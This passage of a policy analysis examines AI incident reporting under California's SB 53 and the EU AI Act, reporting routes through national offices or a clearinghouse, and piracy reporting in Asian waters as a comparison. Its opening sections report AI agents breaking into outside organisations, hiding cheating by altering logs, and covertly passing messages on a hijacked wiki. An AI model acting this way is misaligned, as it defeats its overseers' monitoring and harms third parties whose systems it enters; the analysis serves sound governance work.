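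That last point is uncertain, because the exclusion belongs to the deception category and covers evaluations designed to elicit deception, whereas this one measured hacking. OpenAI's report describes models that tried to erase or alter their own outputs and message logs to hide their cheating from the evaluator. A lawyer could argue that this was deception aimed at the developer's monitoring. The dispute would then be over whether it showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", which seems hard for a company to measure within 15 days.

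A spokesperson for the office defended the outcome, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his stricter SB 1047 would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but has since called for SB 53 to be strengthened. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

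### What OpenAI told the EU

European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had hacked into outside companies during tests, had each informed them "bilaterally" before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials called these contacts briefings and said they would see whether to follow up more formally. A briefing is not necessarily a formal incident report under Article 55.

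Lawyers and policy analysts disagree about how far the duty to report extends. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the breach was reportable but that similar incidents in future may not be. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, points out that the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market and ties the Article 55 duty to market access. OpenAI says the model that did most of the hacking was a research prototype that it never intended to release. OpenAI would have had a stronger case for not reporting the breach if the prototype had acted alone, but its commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that by October the EU was investigating both companies and that it was still unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from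 testing.

OpenAI did file a formal report about a different incident, in which its agents occupied a dormant German wiki for two months and wrote roughly 18,000 posts to pass messages before outside researchers found them. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed receiving the report but would not say when OpenAI sent it. The date matters because the takeover happened in the spring and OpenAI confirmed it publicly only on 5 September. But the agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm, so it isn't obvious which of the Code's deadlines applied, if any.

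The Commission also knew about a third incident, "RubyGems", but OpenAI had filed no formal report on it when Euractiv asked (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv noted that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before the duty to report applies. A company trying to comply could reasonably be unsure what to file.

### Ten incidents and eight criteria

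In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) looked for such gaps more systematically. They drew up a procedure for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, borrowing from public health, finance and other fields, and applied it to ten real incidents. For each, they asked whether the procedure would have triggered escalation, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They also varied the facts, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the answer changed.

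The procedure has eight criteria, which an assessor takes in order:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Do existing rules put it out of scope, as they often do for military uses?
3. Did a model help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone steal a model's weights, or did the developer lose control? Any of these calls for escalation at once, even if nobody has confirmed harm.
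4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, the assessor judges them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and was it at least 4 on a five-point scale?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Did permanent damage in one country have effects in others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness relevant to other systems or countries?

Severe harm that crosses borders also leads to escalation. Near misses that pass the eighth criterion lead to an alert, as do incidents that matter across borders but are not severe enough to escalate. An alert means sharing information or offering help. The assessor discards the rest, which means only that no international response is necessary.

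| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | Chinese-linked cyber-espionage using Claude Code; mass production of non-consensual sexual images with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian-funded influence campaign; the seeding of AI training data with Russian disinformation |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent's public attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
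| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI role; military targeting in Gaza; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

These numbers are not a detection rate, because Gomez and colleagues chose the incidents to cover particular kinds of risk, and ten cases cannot represent them all. The team also tested its own procedure and acknowledges that other assessors might have judged differently. None of the ten incidents went through the EU or California rules. The criticisms of those laws come from comparing their wording, as of April 2026, with the problems the walkthroughs exposed.

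The Hugging Face breach happened too late to be included in the test, but it would almost certainly have met the third criterion because OpenAI had lost control of its agents. Nobody would have needed to wait for an injury or estimate the damage.

### Four ways to miss an incident

*When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, by Gomez and Machado, lists three weaknesses in current rules, and the stress-test paper adds a fourth.

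Requiring confirmed harm before an incident must be reported can delay or prevent reporting. A company that discovers the theft of its model's weights can see the theft but not what the thieves do next. If the law requires an injury first, the company may never learn that it had a duty to report, and by the time anyone else finds out, it may be too late to act. Gomez and colleagues would drop the harm requirement where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and its consequences. International health rules already work this way for a few diseases, including smallpox, where a country must report a single case without waiting to see whether it spreads. In SB 53, only the deception category does not require confirmed harm.

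Judging events one at a time also understates their combined harm. At the peak, Grok users were producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexual images an hour. A single image might score 2 or 3 for severity, while Gomez and colleagues put the whole episode at 4 or 5. The higher score involves some judgement. Against the scale's numerical descriptions, the episode scored no higher than 3 in any category of harm, partly because the scale has no good way of measuring distress or loss of dignity. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to combine incidents that share a root cause, but SB 53 has no such rule.

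Some thresholds are too vague to test. A developer checking whether a model has breached obligations that protect fundamental rights would have to list those obligations, decide what would count as a breach of each, and look for signs of one in its own data, all within days. California's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion are easy to check but exclude a lot of harm. For example, a cyberattack that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 people would fall below both. DORA uses lower thresholds that a firm can check against its own records, such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or €100,000 in losses.

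The longer paper also criticizes the law for treating continuing harm as a single event. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Such harm has no start date from which to count 15 days, so either the condition for reporting is always met or the law doesn't cover the harm at all.

Gomez and colleagues propose a reporting trigger modeled on banks, which expect a certain amount of fraud and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. Suppose that chatbot companies agreed on how to count users in crisis, found a usual rate of seven in 10,000, and set the tolerance at nine. They would not need to report a week at seven, but they would need to report a jump to ten after a model update. However, OpenAI and Anthropic currently measure different things, and they publish occasional studies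 rather than continuous figures. A tolerance would also detect only changes, so if the usual rate were itself unacceptable, companies could stay within the tolerance for years without filing a report.

### Whether near misses should count

GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The main argument for making reporting mandatory comes from Gomez and colleagues, who say that developers see nearly all the early signs of danger but have the least incentive to report them.

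Such a rule might have given officials earlier warning of the Hugging Face breach, depending on which event had to be reported. If OpenAI had been required to report the forbidden internet access that its staff noticed around 26 May within 15 days, California would have heard by about 10 June, a month before the breach. If the 15 days had run from the alert on 27 June, the deadline would have been 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face. The Code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches, applied to the takeover that investigators found on 5 July, would have required a report by 10 July, one day before the break-in began. Any of these reports would have stopped the agents only if an official had read it quickly, seen its importance and persuaded OpenAI to halt the tests. OpenAI's own staff had looked at the June evidence and let the test continue.

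The main objection to broad triggers, which has some merit, is that they bury serious incidents under minor ones. Sidhu and colleagues note that automated monitors already produce so many alerts that sorting them is a significant burden for companies. OpenAI says that all current frontier models sometimes cheat on their tasks, mostly by looking up answers on public websites or in a project's version history. A law that counted every such episode as a near miss would produce an enormous number of reports.

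Suppose an office can read 1,000 reports a year. Under a narrow trigger, it receives 20 reports, ten of them serious, and finds all ten. Under a broad trigger, it receives 5,000, of which 40 are serious. If staff pick reports at random, they read a fifth of them and find about eight serious ones, fewer than under the narrow trigger even though the office received four times as many. To find more than ten, it would have to read more than a quarter of the reports or have some way of sorting them first.

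A near-miss trigger could, for example, require a report only when a model gains unauthorised access to a system outside the company or takes control of the systems meant to contain it, rather than whenever something might have gone wrong. That would cover the agents' takeover of the package service but not a model looking up an answer. Near misses could also have a shorter reporting form and a longer deadline than serious incidents, in line with the distinction Gomez and colleagues draw between alerts and escalations.

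No binding AI law requires near-miss reports yet, so any estimate of how many a narrow trigger would produce is a guess. One clue is OpenAI's early review, which by 28 July had found that the company's models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services during the Hugging Face breach, and "a few" more during other evaluations. More incidents came to light later, including the German wiki, but the total from one of the largest developers still looks closer to dozens than to thousands.

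## Direct reporting and reporting through national focal points

Reportable AI incidents could be reported directly to a clearinghouse or through a national focal point. No international clearinghouse for AI exists yet. The closest comparisons are the EU, which divides AI reports between national and central offices, and nuclear power, where governments and plant operators run separate exchanges.

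### Four possible routes

A report could go to the clearinghouse alone, to a national focal point that forwards it, or to both at once. It could also go to the focal point first, with the developer reporting directly to the clearinghouse if the focal point does not respond by a deadline. The table assumes that the focal point has legal power over the developer and that the clearinghouse has none, as is usual for an international body.

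| Route | Who verifies | Who can compel answers | Who sees trade secrets | Where the report can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer to clearinghouse | Clearinghouse | Nobody | Clearinghouse | At the developer |
| Developer to national office to clearinghouse | National office, then clearinghouse | National office | National office, and the clearinghouse if the office forwards them | At the developer or the national office |
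| Both at once | Each separately | National office | National office, and the clearinghouse unless the developer removes them from its copy | At the developer |
| National office first, direct if it is silent | National office, or the clearinghouse after a silence | National office, if it acts | National office, and the clearinghouse after a silence | At the developer, or at a national office that replies without forwarding |

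The power to compel answers matters because a company's first account may leave out what an investigator most needs. After their agents broke into outside organisations, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the EU's AI Office. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. It wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies and might open formal investigations. A clearinghouse without legal powers would have had to rely on the voluntary documents.

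Even a regulator with legal powers may not get clear, honest answers from companies. Wei and Heim cite a study of American carmakers, whose regulator had been unclear about which defect documents they had to hand over. The companies denied that defects existed and sent confusing replies, and one later recalled cars for the problem the regulator had identified.

Investigators often want information that contains trade secrets, such as logs, details of safeguards and unfixed weaknesses. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary American reporting hub that would let only government agencies see sensitive details of AI systems and give the public a less detailed version. Companies would probably trust such an office more than an international body with staff from rival countries. But a developer could report to both without exposing more secrets, by sending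 the full file to the national office and a one-page notice to the clearinghouse stating which model failed, how it failed and what other companies should check.

A deadline keeps the national office from blocking a report only if the rules carefully define what counts as silence. Otherwise, an office could acknowledge a report the same day and then hold it for a year. The clock should run until the clearinghouse confirms that it has the report.

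### What a parallel copy saves and costs

The time from an incident to the first warning is a simple sum:

delay = detection + internal review + national review + central processing

In the hospital case, suppose the Dutch firm takes nine days to connect the patient's bleed to its assistant. Its engineers and lawyers need five more days to agree on a report. The national office reviews the report for 12 days, and the clearinghouse then takes four days to check it and write a warning to other hospitals.

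| Route | Detection | Internal review | National stage | Central processing | First warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the national office | 9 | 5 | 12 | 4 | Day 30 |
| Direct, or both at once | 9 | 5 | 0 | 4 | Day 18 |
| Direct after seven days of silence | 9 | 5 | 7 | 4 | Day 25 |

The parallel copy saves 12 days, the full length of the national review, and cuts the delay by 40%. If the firm had taken 60 days to detect the problem, the delay would have been 81 days and the copy would have cut it by only 15%. Slow detection and internal review were the main problem in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI warned Hugging Face nearly eight weeks after its staff noticed the agents' forbidden internet access, and a different reporting route would not have shortened that delay.

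Parallel copies also create extra work and mistakes. Suppose developers file 100 reports a year, and AI turns out to have played no part in 20 of them. National reviewers reject 15 of those 20, but they also wrongly reject five of the 80 genuine reports. If everything goes through national offices, the clearinghouse receives 75 genuine reports and five mistaken ones. With parallel copies, it receives 180 documents about 100 events. It gets all 80 genuine reports, but it also has 80 duplicates to match and 20 mistaken reports. If it issued warnings without checking the reports itself, one in five would be wrong, compared with one in 16 under the slower national route.

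Duplicate reports are the easier problem to solve. A shared reference number would let software match the copies, and a single reporting desk would let the company file only once. Wei and Heim write that the US Coast Guard's National Response Center already works as a single desk. It takes reports of environmental damage, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and sends each to the relevant agencies.

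A second report of the same event can also add information. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7% that duplicated reports from elsewhere.

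Mistaken reports are a bigger problem, because a false warning could lead hospitals to switch off a tool that works. The clearinghouse could mark direct reports as unconfirmed and show them only to technical staff at companies and hospitals until the national review is finished. These staff are best placed to act, and they would still gain most of the 12 days.

Parallel copies would also expose weak national offices. In the example, the clearinghouse would directly receive reports of five genuine incidents that the national office never forwarded. It could then estimate the office's forwarding rate, which is the share of reportable events known to the office that the office passes on.

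### How the EU divides its reports

In the EU, the reporting route depends on the type of AI system and its provider. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, reports on high-risk systems go to the authority of the country where the incident happened. The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must "immediately notify the Commission" of every serious incident, even if it has taken no action.

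A national authority may therefore investigate a report but may not hold it back from the Commission. If authorities follow the rule, the Commission will learn of an incident almost as quickly as if the company had also sent it a copy of the report, and the company will have to file only once. Nobody can yet check whether authorities follow the rule, because the EU has deferred the duty, until August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

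In the hospital case, the Dutch firm would report the patient's bleed to an authority in Portugal, where it happened, rather than to one in the Netherlands. But if the prescription assistant is legally a medical device, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, so the bleed would go through the EU's separate reporting system for medical devices. Officials handling those reports might never learn that the same American model had made a similar mistake in a bank.

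The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extends the AI Office's role beyond general-purpose models. It gives the Office sole charge of AI systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions, including AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, mostly stay with national authorities. The Office has had this role since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

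| What failed | Provider reports to | Who hears next |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk system under national supervision | Authority in the country where the incident happened | The Commission, immediately |
| High-risk system under the AI Office | AI Office | Authority in the provider's home country, promptly |
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | AI Office | National authorities, where appropriate |

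For systems under the AI Office, "home country" means the EU country where the provider or its legal representative is based. This could leave out the country where someone was hurt. Suppose an American developer with a legal representative in Ireland sells a tool that uses the developer's own model to rank emergency calls. The tool ranks a stroke in Portugal as a minor complaint, and the caller dies. The developer reports to the AI Office, which must pass the relevant information to Ireland. The AI Office could also tell Portugal, but the provision doesn't require it. If the Dutch firm had built the same tool on the same American model, the Portuguese authority would have been told first.

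If a national authority suspects that a company under the AI Office's supervision has broken the law, it can also use its country's single point of contact to ask the AI Office to look into the matter. The AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act, which is a long wait for a country where a faulty system is still in use.

The AI Office can seek information about the systems it supervises through a simple request or a formal decision. A company may decline a simple request, although it can be fined for a misleading answer. A company must answer a formal decision, and the AI Office can impose a penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover for each day the company refuses. The AI Office must send the company's home authority a copy of the request. The AI Office's inspectors can also enter business premises, copy records and question staff, but only inside the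 EU. If a company obstructs them, they need help from the national authority and sometimes the police.

### Two exchanges in nuclear power

Nuclear power has had both a government exchange and an industry exchange for decades. Wei and Heim note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has separate reporting systems for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors. The IAEA runs the power plant system, the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, jointly with the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency.

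Each participating country appoints a national coordinator, usually at its nuclear regulator. Plants report to the regulator under national law. The coordinator then picks out events with lessons for other countries and submits reports on what happened, why, and what others could learn. Regulators, operators and technical organisations in the participating countries can access these reports, but the public sees only periodic summaries.

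Nuclear plant operators founded their own exchange, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster. Member companies send event reports directly to WANO, without going through a government. WANO's staff analyse the reports and circulate lessons to the other members. They keep the reports confidential, and regulators have no general right of access.

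The same pump failure can therefore enter both systems in different forms. The government system receives events that a national coordinator has selected and a regulator with legal powers has had a chance to check. WANO can receive smaller problems and franker accounts, because the engineers who read them at other plants cannot impose fines, but outsiders can hardly tell whether members report everything they should. Neither exchange can force a plant to answer questions, so both depend on the national regulator for that.

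In AI, the Frontier Model Forum performs some of WANO's functions, but its six members are all American-owned, while WANO includes nearly every company that runs a commercial reactor. Governments have no AI counterpart to the international reporting system, and one would be harder to run through national coordinators. A reactor stays in one country, where the regulator that licensed it knows its design, whereas an AI model can cause harm in 50 countries where its developer has no office and no official has examined the model.

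### The case for national focal points

A national office can act on a report in ways that an international clearinghouse can't. In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes that American developers of frontier models notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could coordinate emergency containment, examine the model to find the cause, and then require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards, including those that had no incident. Ortega based the plan on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

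Before releasing a model, each developer would write a "national security case" arguing that the model poses no unacceptable threat. Any event that weakened a claim in that document would count as an incident. For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot help people without cybersecurity expertise exploit software flaws. If the model then helped such a person exploit one, the developer would have to report it, even if nobody had been harmed.

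An agency with these powers needs a copy of each report, but others can receive the report too. The agency could contain the incident and order changes while a clearinghouse warned other countries. Ortega's plan also covers only publicly released models, so it would not clearly apply to a research prototype that escaped during a test, as OpenAI's did.

National sovereignty is a harder obstacle to direct reporting. A report might reveal that a model had broken into a power grid or a defence ministry, and few governments would let a company tell an international body before telling them. Secrecy or export laws may also forbid the company from sending the details abroad. Even a plan for the United States and China to warn each other, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, would send reports through national points of contact.

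A government could keep control of the sensitive details but still have to disclose that the event happened. EU countries have accepted a duty to tell the Commission about every serious incident involving a high-risk system, but they belong to a union with its own courts and a long history of sharing product-safety warnings. Countries negotiating a global system would probably accept less, so its designers may have to exempt military and intelligence incidents to get countries to join.

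National offices also know more about local conditions. A Portuguese official can read the patient's notes, find out which other hospitals use the assistant, and visit them. An analyst abroad may not be able to tell a software error from an unusual local prescribing practice. This is a good reason for the national office to check the harm, but a weaker reason for everyone else to wait, since the cause may lie in a model that only its developer can examine.

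The remaining argument for reporting through national focal points is security. A central archive of unfixed weaknesses in the world's AI models would be a valuable target for hackers, and a national office could remove the dangerous details before forwarding a report. The developer could also remove them from a direct report, but it might remove details that were only embarrassing as well. A clearinghouse could ask the national office, which has the full file, to confirm that the developer's direct report left out nothing important.

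### The case for direct reporting

Direct reports are faster and make cross-border patterns easier to see. Suppose a model update causes one serious injury in each of 40 countries. Each national office sees a single strange case, and if the offices forward only cases that look like part of a pattern, none of the 40 reports will leave its country. A clearinghouse that received the reports directly might recognise the problem after five or six of them.

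National offices may have reasons to hold back a report beyond a regulator's wish to protect its own reputation. The government might have bought the faulty system, or might want to promote the company that made it. With focal points, this would matter most in the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, because those two national offices could decide much of what the rest of the world learned about accidents with the most capable models.

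Direct reporting prevents national offices from filtering reports, but it lets developers give their own version of events. A developer has at least as much reason as a government to play down an incident, and a clearinghouse without legal powers can't demand the developer's logs. It may therefore be better to limit what national offices can leave out than to bypass them. In CSET's federated framework for the United States, one central authority would set minimum requirements and other bodies would adapt them. An international version could require every national office to report each serious incident within a few days, with the model's name, the type of harm and the suspected cause.

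Scarce expertise is another reason to send reports to a central body. Few countries employ people who can examine a frontier model, and they would all compete for the same small group of experts. Croxton and colleagues estimated that their American hub would cost $10 million to $25 million a year. If all 27 EU countries built one of that size, together they would cost $270 million to $675 million a year. Smaller countries would need smaller offices, but a shared team would still be cheaper than separate national ones and would see many more cases than any single office.

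A shared team also needs reliable funding, because a poorly funded one would delay reports from every country. The European Union's Digital Omnibus says that the AI Office must have adequate resources, and its preamble calls for a sufficient number of permanent staff with technical expertise. Neither passage gives a figure, and both leave funding to the EU's normal budget process.

Direct reporting across borders already happens to some extent, as when OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the European Commission. Both American companies had a strong reason to do so, because they want to sell their models in Europe and the Commission can fine them. A clearinghouse could not offer market access or threaten fines. If the US or Chinese government told its developers not to report abroad, the clearinghouse would need help from regulators elsewhere, who could make direct reports a condition of selling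 AI in their countries.

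## Two piracy reporting centres in the same waters

Since 2006, merchant ships in Asia have been able to report robberies either directly to a reporting centre or through a government. A ship's master can contact a centre in Kuala Lumpur that the shipping industry pays for. The master can also tell a government, whose focal point passes the report to a centre in Singapore. Both centres publish counts for the same waters, which allows a rare comparison of the two routes.

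The Kuala Lumpur centre belongs to the International Maritime Bureau (IMB), a non-profit division of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC). The IMB's *Piracy and Armed Robbery Against Ships* (2025) dates the centre to 1992, when growing piracy had outraged the industry. The centre runs on donations, mostly from marine insurers. The Singapore centre is the Information Sharing Centre (ISC) of ReCAAP, an agreement between governments to combat piracy and armed robbery against ships in Asia, and like the Kuala Lumpur centre it cannot arrest anyone.

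### One robbery, two routes

At 1:20 a.m. on 30 September 2025, three men tied up a crew member in the engine room of the *Delta Maria*, an oil tanker passing through the Singapore Strait. They took some engine spares and left. The crew member freed himself and told the master, who raised the alarm and called Singapore's vessel traffic service. According to ReCAAP ISC (2025), Singapore then broadcast a warning to other ships, alerted its navy and police coast guard, and informed the Indonesian authorities. Singapore's focal point, the port authority's control centre, reported the incident to ReCAAP.

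ReCAAP asks masters to report to the nearest coastal state and to the flag state, the country where the ship is registered. Each focal point is a government agency, and in some countries it is also the rescue coordination centre. It informs ReCAAP as well as the police and other agencies in its own country. Masters may also use other reporting routes, such as calling the IMB.

If the *Delta Maria*'s master had called Kuala Lumpur, staff there would have worked out which authority to alert and stayed in touch until the ship was safe. They would also have warned nearby ships by satellite, emailed shipping companies' security officers, and told the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. The service is free to all ships. The centre handled more than 1,898 emails and calls in 2025, about 14 for every incident it counted, according to Riviera's *International Maritime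 Bureau (IBM) data showed 137 piracy and armed robbery incidents*.

A ship's master can report to the IMB without knowing which country's waters the ship is in or which agency is responsible. Under ReCAAP, the report goes first to an authority that may be able to send a patrol boat.

### Countries outside the agreement

ReCAAP ISC lists focal points in 21 countries, some as far away as Norway and the United States. Indonesia and Malaysia are not among them, although both border the Straits of Malacca and Singapore, where 82% of the incidents ReCAAP counted in 2025 took place. Almost all of those were in the eastbound shipping lane, which runs close to Indonesian islands.

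Incidents in the two countries' ports still reach ReCAAP, often by a roundabout route:

| Ship | Flag | Place | Source of ReCAAP's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nordseraphinea* | Cyprus | Belawan, Indonesia | German focal point |
| *Ken Ann* | Panama | Tanjung Priok, Indonesia | Japanese focal point |
| *Solar Roma* | Liberia | Belawan, Indonesia | British focal point |
| *Athens Spirit* | Bahamas | Balongan, Indonesia | Singaporean focal point |
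| Tanker, name withheld | Marshall Islands | Tarahan, Indonesia | IMO |
| *Verity* | Malaysia | Kota Kinabalu, Malaysia | Singaporean focal point |

None of these ships was registered in the country whose focal point reported the incident. The most likely link between the ship and that country is the ship's owner or manager. ReCAAP also draws on information from shipping companies and from the Indonesian and Malaysian authorities.

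Indonesia also did more than any member to reduce the robberies. Its marine police caught two gangs in July 2025, according to ICC's *Global maritime piracy and armed robbery increased in 2025* (2026). ReCAAP counted 94 incidents in the straits from January to July and 14 from August to December, a drop from about 13 a month to fewer than three.

### Comparing the counts

ReCAAP's totals changed as reports came in. Its quarterly report gave 119 incidents for January to September 2025, and its annual report gave 120 for the same months. The extra incident is the robbery of the *Ken Ann* at Tanjung Priok, Jakarta's port, on 19 September. It appears only in the annual list, so it was added late rather than reclassified. It isn't clear whether the ship, the Japanese focal point or ReCAAP caused the delay.

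The annual total also rose, from 132 incidents for 2025 in ReCAAP's annual report to 133 in ReCAAP ISC (2026) six months later. The added incident may be the one involving the *Saphira*, which IMO's *Reports on Acts of Piracy and Armed Robbery Against Ships* (2026) lists under 22 December but ReCAAP's annual report does not include.

The two centres use the same legal definitions, under which piracy happens on the high seas and armed robbery in waters under a country's jurisdiction. Both count failed attempts. The table compares the centres' figures for January to September 2025, with the *Ken Ann* added to ReCAAP's.

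| Location | ReCAAP | IMB |
|---|---|---|
| Straits of Malacca and Singapore | 97 | 74 |
| Indonesia, outside the straits | 9 | 9 |
| Bangladesh | 4 | 6 |
| India | 3 | 2 |
| Philippines | 2 | 0 |
| Vietnam | 2 | 0 |
| South China Sea | 2 | 0 |
| Malaysia, outside the straits | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 120 | 92 |

ReCAAP's total is 30% higher, and most of the gap comes from the straits, where Singapore's focal point supplied most of the reports. Masters passing through already talk to Singapore's traffic controllers, and many probably saw no need to contact the Kuala Lumpur centre as well. The national route therefore worked best where masters would have contacted the national office anyway.

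ReCAAP did less well in Bangladesh, where it has a focal point but counted two fewer incidents than the IMB. If the centres assign locations in the same way, ReCAAP's list is missing at least two incidents and the IMB's is missing at least 30.

With two lists, it is possible to estimate how many incidents both centres missed. The standard method, which biologists use to count animals, needs the number of incidents that appear on both lists:

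estimated total = first list × second list ÷ incidents on both

Suppose 60 of the IMB's 74 incidents in the straits were also among ReCAAP's 97. The estimated total would be 97 × 74 ÷ 60, or about 120. The two lists together would contain 111 different incidents, so about nine would be on neither. The method assumes that a ship that reports to one centre is no more likely to report to the other. In practice, conscientious masters are probably more likely to report to both, so the true number of missing incidents would be higher.

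A second count also helps to show whether a fall in reports is real or masters have just stopped reporting. In the first half of 2026 ReCAAP counted 21 incidents in the straits, down 74% from 80 a year earlier. (ReCAAP's report puts the fall at 81%, because it compares six months of 2026 with all of 2025.) The IMB counted 13 in the Singapore Straits in the first nine months of 2026, down 82% from 73, according to The Maritime Executive's *Maritime Piracy in 2026 Fell to 1992 Levels Despite Somalia-Yemen Surge* (2026). Both centres recorded a steep fall, although they disagree about how many robberies there were. This is good evidence that the fall was real, though the counts are not quite independent, since the IMB passes its reports to the IMO and ReCAAP uses the IMO as a secondary source.

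The fall may not last. Three robberies in the straits in early November brought ReCAAP's count for 2026 to 28, according to The Straits Times' *Three sea robbery cases in straits of Malacca and Singapore* (2026).

### The dispute over severity

In 2015 ReCAAP's executive director published an open letter defending the centre against media reports that it was playing down piracy. In *Piracy Monitoring Wars* (2015), a commentary published by RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, the former Australian naval commodore Sam Bateman blamed the quarrel partly on how ReCAAP and the IMB counted incidents. He explained that ReCAAP graded each incident by the violence used and the economic loss. The IMB did not, so a theft from an anchored ship and the hijacking of a tanker each added one to its total.

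Bateman thought that the IMB's totals exaggerated the threat, because most incidents were petty thefts and journalists often preferred the raw figures. He also sharply criticised the shipping industry, which was believed to be the source of the complaints about ReCAAP. But the industry had reason to worry, since the IMB counted five hijackings of small tankers in Southeast Asia in the second quarter of 2015.

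ReCAAP's figures for 2025 show how much grading incidents by severity can change how a trend looks. Its scale runs from CAT 1, which includes hijackings and kidnappings, to CAT 4, in which the robbers are unarmed and nobody is hurt. Total incidents rose by 23%, from 107 in 2024 to 132 in 2025, but incidents in the two most serious categories fell from 18 to ten.

Bateman's complaint is out of date because the IMB now grades incidents too, but its scale differs from ReCAAP's. The IMB's top level covers any incident with a direct impact on the crew, including threats. In the first nine months of 2025, the IMB put 20 of its 84 Southeast Asian incidents at that level, while ReCAAP put none of its incidents anywhere in Asia in CAT 1, its most serious category. A newspaper could therefore accurately report that nearly a quarter of incidents were of the most serious kind or that none were, depending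 on which centre it cited.

The centres also disagree about how many incidents involved guns. For the same nine months, the IMB recorded guns in 27 incidents in the Singapore Straits, while ReCAAP's summary for both straits recorded them in five. ReCAAP's descriptions of individual robberies often mention "gun-like objects", including those of at least seven robberies in the straits between 5 June and 6 July. Part of the difference may therefore come from whether each centre counts these objects as guns.

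As a result, the two centres drew different lessons from the same year. ReCAAP's director said the rise in incidents did not mean a matching rise in the threat to trade, because most were petty thefts (MarineLink, *Piracy in Straits of Malacca and Singapore Drops After Arrests*, 2026). The ICC also called the incidents low-level, but stressed that reports of guns in the Singapore Straits had risen from eight to 27.

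### Why masters report late

RSIS and ReCAAP have held two meetings on late and inaccurate reports, with shipping associations, coast guards and other agencies. At the first, in 2018, law enforcement agencies said that poor reporting was a key obstacle to responding promptly and catching robbers. The second, in April 2023, looked for the causes. RSIS's *Maritime Roundtable on “Criticality of Timely and Accurate Reporting of Piracy and Sea Robbery Incidents”* (2023) lists the ones that participants named:

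- The stolen goods are often worth little.
- Reporting involves too much bureaucracy.
- Masters are unsure which authority to tell.
- Crews and coastal authorities may not share a language or communicate well.

The first cause probably accounts for many cases. Robbers took nothing in 56 of the 132 incidents that ReCAAP counted in 2025, and in others they took padlocks, paint or fire nozzles. Reporting can also delay a ship. ReCAAP advises police to keep ships as briefly as possible when they investigate, which suggests that some masters fear delays.

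Reporting times vary from minutes to days. When four men boarded the container ship *CMA CGM Africa Three* in June 2025, Singapore's traffic service received a report within about five minutes. The crew finished searching the ship 36 minutes later, and police completed their investigation on board by 4:30 a.m. That same month, five men with long knives boarded the bulk carrier *Aanya*, and the crew found out more than three days later, during a routine check of security footage. No reporting form could have shortened that delay, because the crew didn't know about the boarding until then.

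The 2023 meeting recommended a simpler reporting template, more trust between ships and authorities, and better use of technology. ReCAAP now promotes a mobile app for reporting, posters that tell crews whom to contact, and an online dashboard of recent incidents. It also asks companies to send security footage with their reports.

There is little evidence that any of this has made reporting faster. The IMB was still expressing concern about late reports in January 2026. The drop in robberies doesn't show that the remedies worked either, since it followed the arrests in Indonesia. ReCAAP partly credits timely reporting for the improvement, which is plausible but hard to check. A fair test would compare the usual time from boarding to first report before and after ReCAAP introduced the app.

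### One centre or two

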